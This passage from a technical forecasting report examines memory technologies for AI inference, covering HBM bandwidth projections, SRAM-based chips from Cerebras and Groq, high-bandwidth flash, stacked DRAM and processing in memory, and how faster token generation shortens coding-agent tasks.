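The middle case is close to the long-run trend. If bandwidth grew at the 33% a year implied by Ma and Patterson's figures, a processor would have 60 TB per second in 2030. At Micron's rate, it would have somewhat less than 77 TB per second. If the 2022 to 2026 growth rate of 55% a year continued, it would have 110 TB per second, slightly more than in the high case. Tom's Hardware estimates 80 to 96 TB per second for the end of the decade, assuming 20 to 24 stacks at 4 TB per second each.

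Power makes the high case difficult. At 25 watts per TB per second, its memory would use about 2.4 kilowatts, or about 2 if Samsung meets its efficiency goal. AgentWiki puts the power of an entire Rubin package at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The middle case needs about 1.3 kilowatts for memory, which leaves more power for arithmetic. The high case also requires HBM5 to arrive ahead of the usual schedule, so the low case seems more likely.

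In the middle case, most of the growth comes from bigger packages. If 16 stacks need four processor dies, bandwidth per die rises only 40% in four years. A forecaster estimating the speed of a rack should use the total bandwidth per package, if the rack still holds 72 processors. Bandwidth per die is safer for estimating the cost of a token.

Bandwidth would probably fall further behind arithmetic. If the speed of 4-bit arithmetic keeps tripling every two years, a processor in 2030 will do about 315 million billion operations per second. With 54 TB per second of bandwidth, its balance point would be around 5,900 operations per byte, more than three times Rubin's. But chipmakers may decide that so much arithmetic isn't worthwhile and use some of the silicon and power for memory instead.

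The earlier example shows what the cases mean for users. In it, Kimi K2.6 serves 100 users with 8,500 tokens of context each on a rack of 72 processors. The calculation keeps Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency and one token per pass, and compares Epoch AI's fixed delay of 5 ms with a delay of 1 ms.

| Case | Tokens/s per user, 5 ms delay | Tokens/s per user, 1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, today's measured rack | 130 | 270 |
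| Rubin, 2026 | 163 | 471 |
| Low, 2030 | 172 | 555 |
| Middle, 2030 | 185 | 714 |
| High, 2030 | 192 | 820 |

With the longer delay, users in the high case get tokens only 11% faster than in the low case, even though their processors have 3.7 times the bandwidth. With the shorter delay, they get tokens 48% faster. For a model of this size, studying delays between chips can therefore improve a forecast of speed in 2030 more than narrowing the range for HBM. With larger models and longer contexts, reading memory takes up more of each pass, so the choice between the three cases matters more.

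## Judging chips that hold the model in on-chip memory

Some processors keep the weights in SRAM instead of HBM. In 2026 OpenAI began running its large models on such chips, and Nvidia began selling racks of them. These chips hold the speed records for large models, but each stores so little that one model needs a dozen wafer-sized processors or about a thousand ordinary-sized ones. A forecaster has to judge how much of the speed comes from the memory and whether enough buyers will pay for that speed.

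### Why SRAM is fast and holds little

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, accessed through a single transistor. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, so it takes up far more area. But chipmakers can build SRAM with the same process as the arithmetic circuits and place it among them. The data then travels a very short distance inside the chip and isn't limited by the 2,048 data pins of an HBM stack.

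The largest example is the WSE-3 from Cerebras, a processor that takes up a whole silicon wafer. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) lists 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second, compared with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB per second for an H100. The wafer has 900,000 cores, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026). Each core therefore has about 49 kilobytes of memory and reads only 23 GB per second, so the wafer's high bandwidth comes from all the cores reading at once.

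Stratechery's 6,000-to-1 bandwidth ratio compares an entire wafer with one chip. The wafer has 56 times the area of Nvidia's largest GPU, so the ratio is about 110 to 1 for the same area of processor silicon.

Capacity is unlikely to grow much. SRAM already fills half of the wafer, and 虎嗅网 reports that SRAM became no denser between the 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer manufacturing processes. At today's density, a wafer filled entirely with SRAM would hold about 88 GB.

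The next table shows how many chips a model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs. NVIDIA gives the Groq 3 figures.

| Chip | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once | Chips for 500 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 3 microseconds | 2,174 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3 microseconds | 1,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 microseconds | 12 |
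| Nvidia Rubin (HBM4) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds | 2 |

These are minimums. With scale factors, the weights average about 4.5 bits each and need 13 wafers or 1,125 Groq 3 chips, not counting memory for caches. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 32 wafers even at exactly 4 bits per weight.

### How the chips share a model

Cerebras gives each wafer several whole layers. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that the weights stay on the wafers while tokens pass from one wafer to the next. This arrangement, called a pipeline, is slow on GPUs because each chip can take milliseconds to read its share of the weights. A wafer reads its entire memory in 2 microseconds, so a dozen wafers reading in sequence take about 25 microseconds.

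The slow links between wafers matter little in a pipeline. A wafer can send only 150 GB per second, less than a sixth of what one Nvidia GPU can, and 虎嗅网 considers this a hard limit. But for each token of Kimi K2.6, one wafer sends the next only a vector of 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which takes 0.1 microseconds. The heavier traffic between experts stays on the wafer, where the network has more than 200 times the bandwidth of the links in an NVL72 rack, according to Cerebras (2026).

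A wafer's external links are too slow to supply weights as it needs them. Refilling its 44 GB of on-chip memory would take 0.3 seconds, so a model that doesn't fit on the wafers loses nearly all the speed advantage.

Memory must also hold users' caches, which take 35 kilobytes per token for Kimi K2.6. If each user has 128,000 tokens of context, one additional wafer holds the caches of about 10 users, and one Rubin processor holds those of 64. Stratechery expects growing caches, more than growing models, to make Cerebras's chips impractical for many jobs.

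Groq's design spreads each layer over many small chips. A compiler plans every operation and every transfer between chips in advance, so the chips don't lose time coordinating while they run. Nvidia licensed this technology in December 2025 in a $20 billion deal and hired several of Groq's leading engineers. Nvidia's LPX rack links 256 Groq 3 chips, with a total of 128 GB of SRAM and about 40,000 TB per second of memory bandwidth, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. A trillion 4-bit weights would nearly fill the SRAM in four racks.

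Nvidia keeps the caches outside those racks. According to daily.dev's summary of the design, Rubin processors handle prefill, store the caches and compute attention, while the Groq chips compute the feed-forward networks and experts. The Groq chips can also generate the drafts for speculative decoding.

Data must then travel from Rubin to the Groq chips and back for every layer. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, so a pass needs 122 transfers. If each took 1.5 microseconds, the value Davies and colleagues use for exchanges in a large group of chips, the transfers alone would limit a user to about 5,500 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At 5 microseconds each, the limit would be about 1,600.

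The benefit also shrinks as contexts get longer, because Rubin still reads the caches from HBM. With 100 users of Kimi K2.6 and 8,500 tokens of context each, a pass reads about 440 GB of weights and 30 GB of cache, so moving the experts to SRAM removes more than 90% of the HBM traffic. With 128,000 tokens each, the caches come to 450 GB, and the move removes about half of the traffic.

### What runs on these systems, and how fast

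OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware was a reduced coding model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that it generates over 1,000 tokens per second and was the first GPT model to run on non-Nvidia chips. In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras for selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard.

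OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Kimi K2.6 is a better test of whether SRAM can serve a model with a trillion parameters. In May, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it on Cerebras at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median provider. With a 10,000-token input, the full response, including reasoning, took 5.6 seconds. However, the firm tested a private endpoint, and Cerebras offers the model only in trials for businesses, so it could run slower under heavy public use.

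VentureBeat (2026) wrote at the time that no GPU provider had come close to Cerebras's speed. Crusoe's GPU service has since reached 449 tokens per second on models of the same family, so Cerebras is now only about 2.2 times as fast.

Nvidia's LPX rack went into full production in August. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on it with Gemma 4 31B and 100,000 tokens of context, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The long context makes this a demanding test of the caches, but the weights are easy to hold because they take up 62 GB at 16 bits and fit into half a rack. The first cloud customer, Nebius, planned to switch on its racks later in 2026, according to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026).

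GPUs are also catching up in OpenAI's own service. Harris (2026) announced on October 1, in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, that the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra runs on Blackwell GPUs at up to 8 times the speed of Standard. OpenAI had used its own models to improve the software that runs on the GPUs.

| Model | Total parameters | Hardware | Tokens/s per user | Figure from |
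|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 | 1 trillion | GPUs at Crusoe | 430 to 449 | Kejzman and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | undisclosed | Blackwell GPUs | up to 8 times Standard | Harris |

Investors took OpenAI's choice of GPUs as bad news for Cerebras. 杨 reports in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* that Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week after OpenAI also picked GPUs for the Ultrafast version of another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Citi analysts thought the fall was an overreaction. They expect AI companies to launch new models on their in-house chips and move them to Cerebras later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Cerebras a close partner.

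### How much of the speed comes from the memory

At 981 tokens per second, each token takes 1.02 ms. Cerebras uses speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass. If the average is three, a pass takes about 3 ms. Reading all 500 GB of weights at the rated bandwidth takes 24 microseconds. Even if the wafers reached only 30% of that bandwidth, as GPUs did in Epoch AI's fit, reading the weights would take 79 microseconds, or less than 3% of the pass.

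Cerebras's machines are therefore close to the case of infinitely fast memory in the earlier calculations. Doubling their bandwidth would make Kimi K2.6 only about 1% faster. The time not spent reading memory probably goes to drafting, moving results between cores and wafers, and fixed delays for each of the 61 layers.

Forecasters can use this to estimate roughly how much HBM slows the models people use today. The wafers have thousands of times the bandwidth of a GPU and run a trillion-parameter model about twice as fast as the best GPU service. The comparison is imperfect because the two services also differ in software, number of users and drafting method. But a forecast that multiplied today's GPU speeds by the ratio of SRAM to HBM bandwidth would be too high by a factor of hundreds.

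Cerebras probably has room to improve as well. Without speculative decoding, Sankaralingam's limit for Kimi K2 is 2,600 tokens per second on hardware with much slower memory but very fast communication between chips.

### Weights fixed in the circuit

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds the weights into the chip's circuits during manufacturing. Its first product, announced in February 2026, contains only Llama 3.1 8B. The company reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, which is about 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. This speed is possible partly because the whole model is on one chip, which doesn't have to exchange data with other chips.

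The chip can never run a different base model, though it has some SRAM for the cache and for small add-on weights that adjust the model's behavior. Taalas says it can make a chip for a new model by redesigning only two of the chip's layers, which takes about two months. Taalas also compressed many of the weights to 3 bits and acknowledges some loss of quality.

A chip that takes two months to make can be outdated by the time it arrives. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras on August 13 and was selling the faster version of GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later, so a chip made for Sol would have arrived after its successor. Size is another obstacle. At the density of the first product, a trillion weights would take 125 chips, which would again have to exchange results. Fixed weights make more sense for a small model that does one job in huge volume for years, such as transcribing speech.

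### What buyers pay for speed

Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient for large models. Cerebras now runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, with all its weights in SRAM, so the objection is now mainly about cost. Davies and colleagues conclude that DRAM designs produce more tokens per dollar and per watt than SRAM designs. In the earlier example with Llama 405B, SRAM needed about six times as many chips as HBM4 for 25% more speed.

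Nvidia concedes part of this objection by leaving the caches in HBM. The LPX rack also has 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*, but this memory is too slow to replace SRAM during decode. If its modules are like those in Ma and Patterson's comparison, they deliver about 10 TB per second in total, and reading 500 GB of weights would take about 50 ms.

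The makers reply that fast tokens sell for more. The condition for this to work is simple:

price of fast tokens ÷ price of standard tokens > tokens per dollar on the standard system ÷ tokens per dollar on the fast system

OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows how large the premium is. The prices below are for GPT-6 Astra, per million tokens.

| Service | Input | Output | Compared with Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
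| Flex (slower) | $5 | $25 | 0.5× |
| Standard | $10 | $50 | 1× |
| Fast | $20 | $100 | 2× |
| Ultrafast | $60 | $300 | 6× |

At the Ultrafast price, a system that produces a sixth as many tokens per dollar of hardware as a standard one earns the same revenue per dollar. That looks hard to do on GPUs. In SemiAnalysis's GB200 test, the fastest setting produced a twelfth as many tokens per chip as the slowest, so even at six times the price it would have earned half as much per chip. ServeTheHome describes a similar drop in Nvidia's chart for Rubin, which Nvidia uses to argue for adding LPX racks.

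But OpenAI uses GPUs to sell GPT-6 Astra at up to 8 times the Standard speed for that same sixfold price. New software may have given it a much better trade-off between speed and cost, or it may earn enough on Standard tokens to afford a loss on the fast ones. In either case, customers are paying $300 per million tokens for speed, whether or not it comes from SRAM. A provider with SRAM chips therefore has to beat what GPUs already offer at that price.

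The premium could also shrink. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges only 3 times the Standard rate for Ultrafast until the end of February 2027, and 6 times after that. At the lower price, a fast system has to produce a third as many tokens as a standard one to earn the same revenue. Nvidia's projection that LPX will bring in 10 times more revenue per watt depends on assumed prices for several classes of tokens.

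List prices don't show how many tokens customers buy at each speed, and opinions on this differ. Stratechery argues that people pay for speed while they are waiting for an answer, but that agents working unattended will need large, cheap memory more than speed. Nvidia argues that small delays add up for agents because they generate tokens in long chains of steps. OpenAI offers slower service at half its standard price and faster service at six times the standard price, which suggests that both kinds of demand exist.

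Cerebras's accounts are the closest thing to a test of whether using SRAM is profitable. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $231 million, more than analysts expected, but the gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% they expected, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Delivering the products and services therefore cost 80 cents per dollar of sales, before research and other operating expenses. Fast growth can depress margins for a while, and Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that the shares rose 17% on the revenue and a new deal with Microsoft. The results so far show strong demand, but they don't show that Cerebras can meet it cheaply.

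OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, worth more than $10 billion, is weaker evidence of the value of speed than its size suggests, because OpenAI's money also buys a stake in its supplier. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received almost free rights to buy shares, which could give it about 12% of the company.

Smaller models could still change the economics. 虎嗅网 describes the investment in Cerebras as a bet that a model with 120 billion parameters will soon match today's trillion-parameter models, and suggests that the 44 GB on one wafer would then be enough. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 60 GB and would need two wafers, still far fewer than the twelve a trillion-parameter model needs. The bet fails if developers use the same progress to improve their largest models and customers keep choosing those.

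Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would fill about a quarter of his data-center space for coding with Groq chips and the rest with Vera Rubin systems. Huang sells both, so his estimate isn't neutral, but he treats SRAM as a premium addition to HBM even in coding, the market where speed is easiest to sell.

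## Judging flash, stacked DRAM and computing near memory

SRAM chips give up capacity for speed. Other proposals stack flash instead of DRAM to hold more, put DRAM on top of the processor to read it faster, or move some of the arithmetic to the memory. Ma and Patterson recommend research on all three, and on faster networks between chips. They would accept lower network bandwidth for shorter delays, because decode sends many small messages. For example, a network could need fewer hops, or its switches could add up partial results on the way.

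The table compares the memory proposals with ordinary HBM, mostly using Ma and Patterson's rough figures.

| Proposal | Bandwidth | Capacity | Energy per byte read | Poorly suited to | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | Similar | About 10× | Up to 2× | Data that changes often | Samples due in 2027 |
| Processor in the HBM base die | Same | Same | A half to a third | Heavy arithmetic | Research designs |
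| DRAM stacked on the processor | Higher | Lower per chip | Lower | Large models on few chips | Concepts |
| Processing inside DRAM dies | 5–10× per watt | Lower | Very low | Models that are hard to split up | Chips built |

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash, or HBF, is much faster than an ordinary flash card because it stacks flash dies on a base die, as in HBM, and reads from hundreds of places at once. Each die contains many planes, which work in parallel. A plane reads one page of about 4 KB at a time and takes 1 to 4 microseconds to do it, so:

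read bandwidth = planes × page size ÷ time per page

*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes 25 planes per die and 1 microsecond to read a page. A stack of 16 dies would have 400 planes and deliver 1.64 TB per second, about the same as an HBM4 stack. The flash stack would hold 512 GB, or 32 GB per die, even with only one bit per cell. Storing more bits per cell would increase capacity but make the flash slower and less durable.

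Existing flash is well short of this speed. According to Son and colleagues, 16 dies of the fastest current types, from Samsung and Kioxia, deliver 87 and 262 GB per second respectively. They project that a stack based on such technology would reach 350 GB per second. The first HBF specification, published in August 2026, has three speed grades from roughly 0.4 to 3.0 TB per second, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*. A forecaster therefore needs to know a product's grade, because the slowest is hardly faster than the projected 350 GB per second.

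The long delay before each read is a minor problem for most weights, because a server reads them in a fixed order and can request them early. It can't request an expert's weights until the routing step has picked that expert. If each of a model's 61 layers waited 2 microseconds for its experts, the delay would add 0.12 ms per token. That is small next to the fixed 5 ms on today's racks, but it would matter on a system aiming for thousands of tokens per second.

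Flash also loses speed because it returns a whole page even when the GPU needs only part of it. GPUs multiply matrices in small square tiles. In a tile of 128 by 128 8-bit weights, each row takes up 128 bytes, but a flash page is 32 times as large. In simulations in *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the excess reads and resulting waits made GPUs with flash 1.6 to 6.7 times slower than GPUs with only HBM. Rearranging the weights so that each page holds a 64-by-64 block, and fetching pages early, cut the slowdown to 10% or less.

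### How flash wears out

A one-bit flash cell survives about 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing. Weights don't change while a model is in use, so Ma and Patterson would store them in flash, along with slow-changing context such as a large code base or the web pages behind a search tool. They would keep the KV cache in DRAM because it grows with every token. Each layer's intermediate results are even less suitable for flash. Son and colleagues found that writing them there would increase write traffic up to 100-fold.

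Researchers disagree about whether flash can hold the cache. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlashAccel* that it can, now that models compress their keys and values. In their most demanding case, a GPU writes 988 MB of cache per second, enough to rewrite its 1,152 GB of flash about 130,000 times in five years. This exceeds the usual limit, but they assume that the flash could survive a million cycles if it only had to retain data for days instead of years. Son and colleagues simulated faster GPUs and found that three years of cache writes would far exceed 100,000 cycles in most cases.

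Smaller caches strengthen Wang and colleagues' case. They assume 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 890 bytes, so it would wear the flash about an eightieth as much per token. But there is also less need for flash to store such a small cache.

Reading flash wears it out even if the data never changes, because each read slightly disturbs the rest of its block, and after enough reads the controller has to copy the block elsewhere and erase the original. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) assumes a limit of a million reads per block. A block has 1,024 pages, so a model that reads every page 50 times per second reaches the limit in about 20 seconds. The paper estimates that the most heavily used blocks would last 29 days on average if they could be erased and rewritten 100,000 times, and 8 years with a hoped-for 10 million.

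Spreading the wear evenly over all blocks would help, but a stack in constant use would still go through 100,000 cycles in about a year. Reading a full stack at 1.6 TB per second takes 0.32 seconds and adds 1,024 reads to every block. The estimate assumes a million reads per copy, the favorable end of the range of 100,000 to a million that Oliveira and colleagues give for this kind of flash. Flash makers haven't published endurance figures for HBF, so its lifetime is still one of the largest unknowns.

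Copying can also slow the model down, since moving one block takes about 55 ms. In the simulation, copying blocks on planes in use made decode 20 times slower on average. Oliveira and colleagues avoid the delay by adding a spare plane to each die, which takes 3.1% more area.

### What the simulations compare

Nobody can yet test HBF in a server, so the evidence on its performance comes from simulations. The results depend heavily on what researchers compare HBF with.

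| Study | Flash per GPU | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 7 or 8 stacks, 512 GB and 1.6 TB/s each, replacing HBM4 | 8 GPUs with 288 GB of HBM4 each | 1.3 to 5.3 times the batch size |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 stacks, 192 GB and 0.77 TB/s each, added to HBM | 8 H200s | 2.5 times the throughput per GPU |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 8 stacks, 512 GB and 1 TB/s each, added to HBM | The fewest B200s that can hold the weights | 2.2 times the throughput per GPU |

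The first two results assume a limit of 100 ms per token, or 10 tokens per second for each user, which is slow by current standards. With this limit, Son and colleagues needed at least four HBM4 GPUs to serve either of two Llama models, but only one GPU with flash. When they lowered the flash bandwidth to 0.35 TB per second, the batches were often smaller than with HBM4, and up to 95% of the flash went unused because the server couldn't read more users' caches in time.

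The benefit also shrinks for operators who already have many GPUs. With 16 GPUs and long contexts, replacing all the HBM4 with flash raised Llama 4's throughput by only 4.1% under a limit of 50 ms per token and by 14.8% with no limit.

Wang and colleagues store most of their models' weights at 16 bits, which makes the shortage of HBM worse than it needs to be. In one example, Llama 405B takes up 810 GB of the 1,128 GB on eight H200s. Each request needs 10 GB of cache, so only about 30 fit, compared with 110 on the flash system at 50 ms per token. Storing the weights at 4 bits would make room for about 90 requests without any flash. The flash system would gain from this too, but its batch would be less than twice as large as the one without flash, instead of 3.7 times as large.

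Oliveira and colleagues get their gain mainly by using fewer GPUs. When a mixture of experts is spread over several GPUs, those with fewer experts to read wait for those with more. With one user, the HBM-only GPUs spent 74% to 85% of their time waiting, while the flash system avoided this delay by running on a single GPU. The HBM-only systems had four to eight GPUs, so even when flash had its largest advantage, 3.7 times the throughput per GPU, four HBM-only GPUs together would still be slightly faster for the user. The 1,205-fold gain in the abstract is relative to a GPU that reads its weights from an ordinary solid-state drive.

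The studies also disagree about power. Wang and colleagues assume that reading a bit takes 8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and Oliveira and colleagues assume 20. At 1.6 TB per second, a stack would then use about 100 or 260 watts, respectively, while Ma and Patterson expect less than 80. If the higher figures are right, heat may keep real stacks well below their rated speed. Using fewer GPUs can still save energy overall. In the simulation by Oliveira and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models used 10% to 28% less energy per token with flash, but the dense Llama 405B used 64% more.

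### Cost and timing of flash

According to Wang (2026), in *HBF could cut AI memory costs but squeeze NAND supply*, HBF would cost about a tenth as much per gigabyte to manufacture as HBM4. An HBF stack holds 10 to 14 times as much as an HBM4 stack, so the two would cost about the same to make. HBF would therefore make capacity much cheaper but hardly change the cost of bandwidth. Wang also warns that HBF needs far more wafer capacity than ordinary flash, which could raise prices for solid-state drives.

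The schedule has already slipped. In August 2025, Sandisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first devices using them in early 2027. Sandisk (2026) and SK hynix published their specification on August 3, 2026, and Google, where Ma and Patterson work, has joined their consortium, according to StorageReview's *High Bandwidth Flash Gets Its First Open Spec*. Later that month, TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) reported that Sandisk had finished the design of its first die and that analysts expected samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

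Sandisk still has to make enough working dies, stack them 8 or 16 high, and test their heat and endurance, according to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*. It may also lack a factory for HBF, because it makes flash jointly with Kioxia, which is neutral on HBF and proposes a different design, according to ServerNews' *SanDisk сделала ставку на HBF, но выпускать её пока негде* (2026). Servers that use a new memory usually arrive about a year after it does, so 2029 is a more cautious date for wide use than 2028.

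### DRAM stacked on the processor

HBM connects through the processor's edge, so its bandwidth grows with the length of that edge and not with the area of the chip (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026, *RPU*). A chip twice as long and twice as wide has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory. If the DRAM is on top of the processor, vertical connections can cover the whole surface, and bandwidth can grow with the area too. The data also travels a shorter distance, which saves energy.

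Ma and Patterson describe two versions. The first puts arithmetic circuits in the base die of an HBM stack, which keeps HBM's bandwidth but cuts its power by a factor of 2 to 3. The second is a custom stack with more and denser connections, which also raises bandwidth, though they don't say by how much. The NVIDIA limit study assumes 30 TB per second and 36 GB for each stacked chip. At those figures, a chip could read its whole memory in 1.2 ms, about nine times as fast as the study's HBM4 chip, but a model would need over five times as many chips.

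Heat is the main obstacle, because a stack has less surface for cooling than the same chips side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. For one user and 4-bit weights, a chip does four operations per byte, so reading 30 TB per second requires only 120 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what Rubin can do. But a dense model with a batch of 100 would need about a third of Rubin's arithmetic rate. A stacked chip that runs slowly to stay cool would therefore be fast for a few users but gain less from batching or speculative decoding.

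Adiletta and colleagues propose a way to gain bandwidth without stacking DRAM on the processor. They divide the processor into many small chips, which gives it 600 mm of usable edge, compared with the H100's 60 mm for the same area. They also shrink the memory stacks. One stack design holds only 768 MB but delivers 256 GB per second, so the chip can read all of it in 3 ms. This memory costs 81% more per gigabyte than HBM3E but provides five times the bandwidth per dollar.

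In their simulation, this system ran Llama 405B with as little as 1/45 of the delay of H100s using the same total power. Part of that gain comes from using the bandwidth better. When they measured four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, decode used only 32% of the rated bandwidth, close to the 30% that Epoch AI estimated for newer chips.

Stacked DRAM is further from the market than flash. Ma and Patterson give research designs and a 2023 AMD concept as examples, and they think the industry may first need a standard for connecting the memory to the processor. Stacked DRAM belongs in a forecaster's optimistic case for 2030.

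### Processing in memory and near memory

Papers often use "processing in memory" for any design that moves arithmetic closer to the data. Ma and Patterson use it only when the processor and memory are on the same die. They use "processing near memory" when the processor and memory are on separate dies close together, which includes DRAM stacked on a processor.

| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
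|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, compared with standard memory | 5–10× | 2–5× |
| Piece of the model for each processor | 32–64 MB | 16–32 GB |
| Arithmetic circuits | Slower and less efficient if built in a DRAM process | Built in a normal logic process |
| Memory density | Lower, because circuits take up space | Unchanged |

Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory for data centers, mainly because it lets a model be split into larger pieces (second row). A 500 GB model such as Kimi K2.6 would need 16 to 32 of these pieces. Processing in memory would need at least 7,800 smaller ones, which would have to exchange results far more often. They also doubt that a DRAM die can supply enough power and cooling for the arithmetic.

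A mixture-of-experts model would leave nearly all the memory idle if each expert were stored in one small piece of it. An expert in Kimi K2.6 would fit in such a piece, since its roughly 43 million weights take up 21 MB, but a single token uses only eight experts in a layer, plus the shared one. To use the memory's full bandwidth, the software would have to split each expert across many memory banks and combine the results. A busy server would have less of this problem because its tokens use most of the experts, but it would need more arithmetic in each bank.

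The best argument for processing in memory is its efficiency. Ma and Patterson concede that it has higher bandwidth per watt and uses less power to move data. They think it could work on phones, which serve one user, run smaller models and have little energy to spare. In data centers, the strongest case for it is attention, because batching doesn't reduce the data that must be read for each request. Wang and colleagues cite designs that run attention inside DRAM, but note that these mainly target the original form of attention, which does little arithmetic per byte. Multi-head latent attention does roughly 240 operations per byte, which would be difficult for small processors on a memory die.

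### A model with 10 trillion parameters

Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters and uses 300 billion of them for each token, about the same share as Kimi K2. At 4 bits, its weights take up 5 TB and the active ones 150 GB. The table compares HBM4 stacks like Rubin's (36 GB and 2.4 TB per second), flash stacks (512 GB and 1.6 TB per second) and the stacked chips of the NVIDIA study (36 GB and 30 TB per second).

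The last two columns are calculated using Epoch AI's 30% bandwidth efficiency and 5 ms fixed delay. The calculation counts only the active weights for a single user but all 5 TB for a busy server. It excludes caches and assumes one token per pass.

| Memory | Units | Time to read active weights | Time to read all weights | Tokens/s, single user | Tokens/s per user, busy server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
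| HBM4 | 139 stacks | 0.45 ms | 15 ms | 154 | 18 |
| Flash, just enough to fit | 10 stacks | 9.4 ms | 313 ms | 28 | 1 |
| Flash, as many stacks as HBM4 | 139 stacks | 0.67 ms | 22 ms | 138 | 13 |
| DRAM stacked on processors | 139 chips | 0.04 ms | 1.2 ms | 195 | 111 |

Flash cuts the number of stacks from the 139 needed with HBM4 to 10, so the weights could fit beside two processors instead of 18. But those 10 stacks take about 20 times as long as the HBM4 stacks to read the active weights. With 139 flash stacks, the system is nearly as fast as with HBM4 and has 71 TB of capacity, 14 times as much as the model needs. Stacked DRAM needs as many units as HBM4 but reads the weights 12.5 times as fast. A single user would hardly notice the faster reads because of the 5 ms delay. With a 1 ms delay, that user would get about 890 tokens per second with stacked DRAM, 400 with HBM4 and 31 with 10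 flash stacks.

Flash also saves mostly on capacity. At the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein warned of, 5 TB of HBM4 would cost $265,000. If the price of flash matched its lower manufacturing cost, the same capacity would cost about $27,000. The 10 flash stacks would use at most 0.8 kilowatts, and the HBM4 about 8. But reading the active weights for one token would take up to 7 joules from flash and about 4 from HBM4, so flash would use less power because it reads more slowly.

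The extra capacity is more useful when each token needs only a small part of it. A flash stack can deliver at most 80 of its 512 GB in 50 ms. An operator could fill the rest with experts that few tokens use, or with other models that share the machine. A busy server that reads nearly every expert in each pass would still need many stacks of either flash or HBM.

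## Estimating how much sooner an AI agent finishes its task

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's context for the next step. Faster token generation shortens only part of this loop, because the agent also runs tools and tests, loads web pages and often waits for a person:

task time = start-up + steps × (queueing + prefill + decode + tools) + waiting for people

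Amdahl's law, which computer designers have used since the 1960s, gives the overall gain when one part gets faster:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If a task takes 10 minutes and generation is 60% of that, making generation 10 times faster cuts its 6 minutes to 36 seconds. The other 4 minutes don't change, so the task takes 4.6 minutes, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant generation would leave those 4 minutes, so the task can never run more than 2.5 times as fast. Making generation 20 times faster instead of 10 saves only another 18 seconds.

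### Where coding agents spend their time

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. The model took 41% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's answer, and tools took nearly all the rest. If the model generated text 10 times as fast, the agents would finish this work about 1.6 times as fast.

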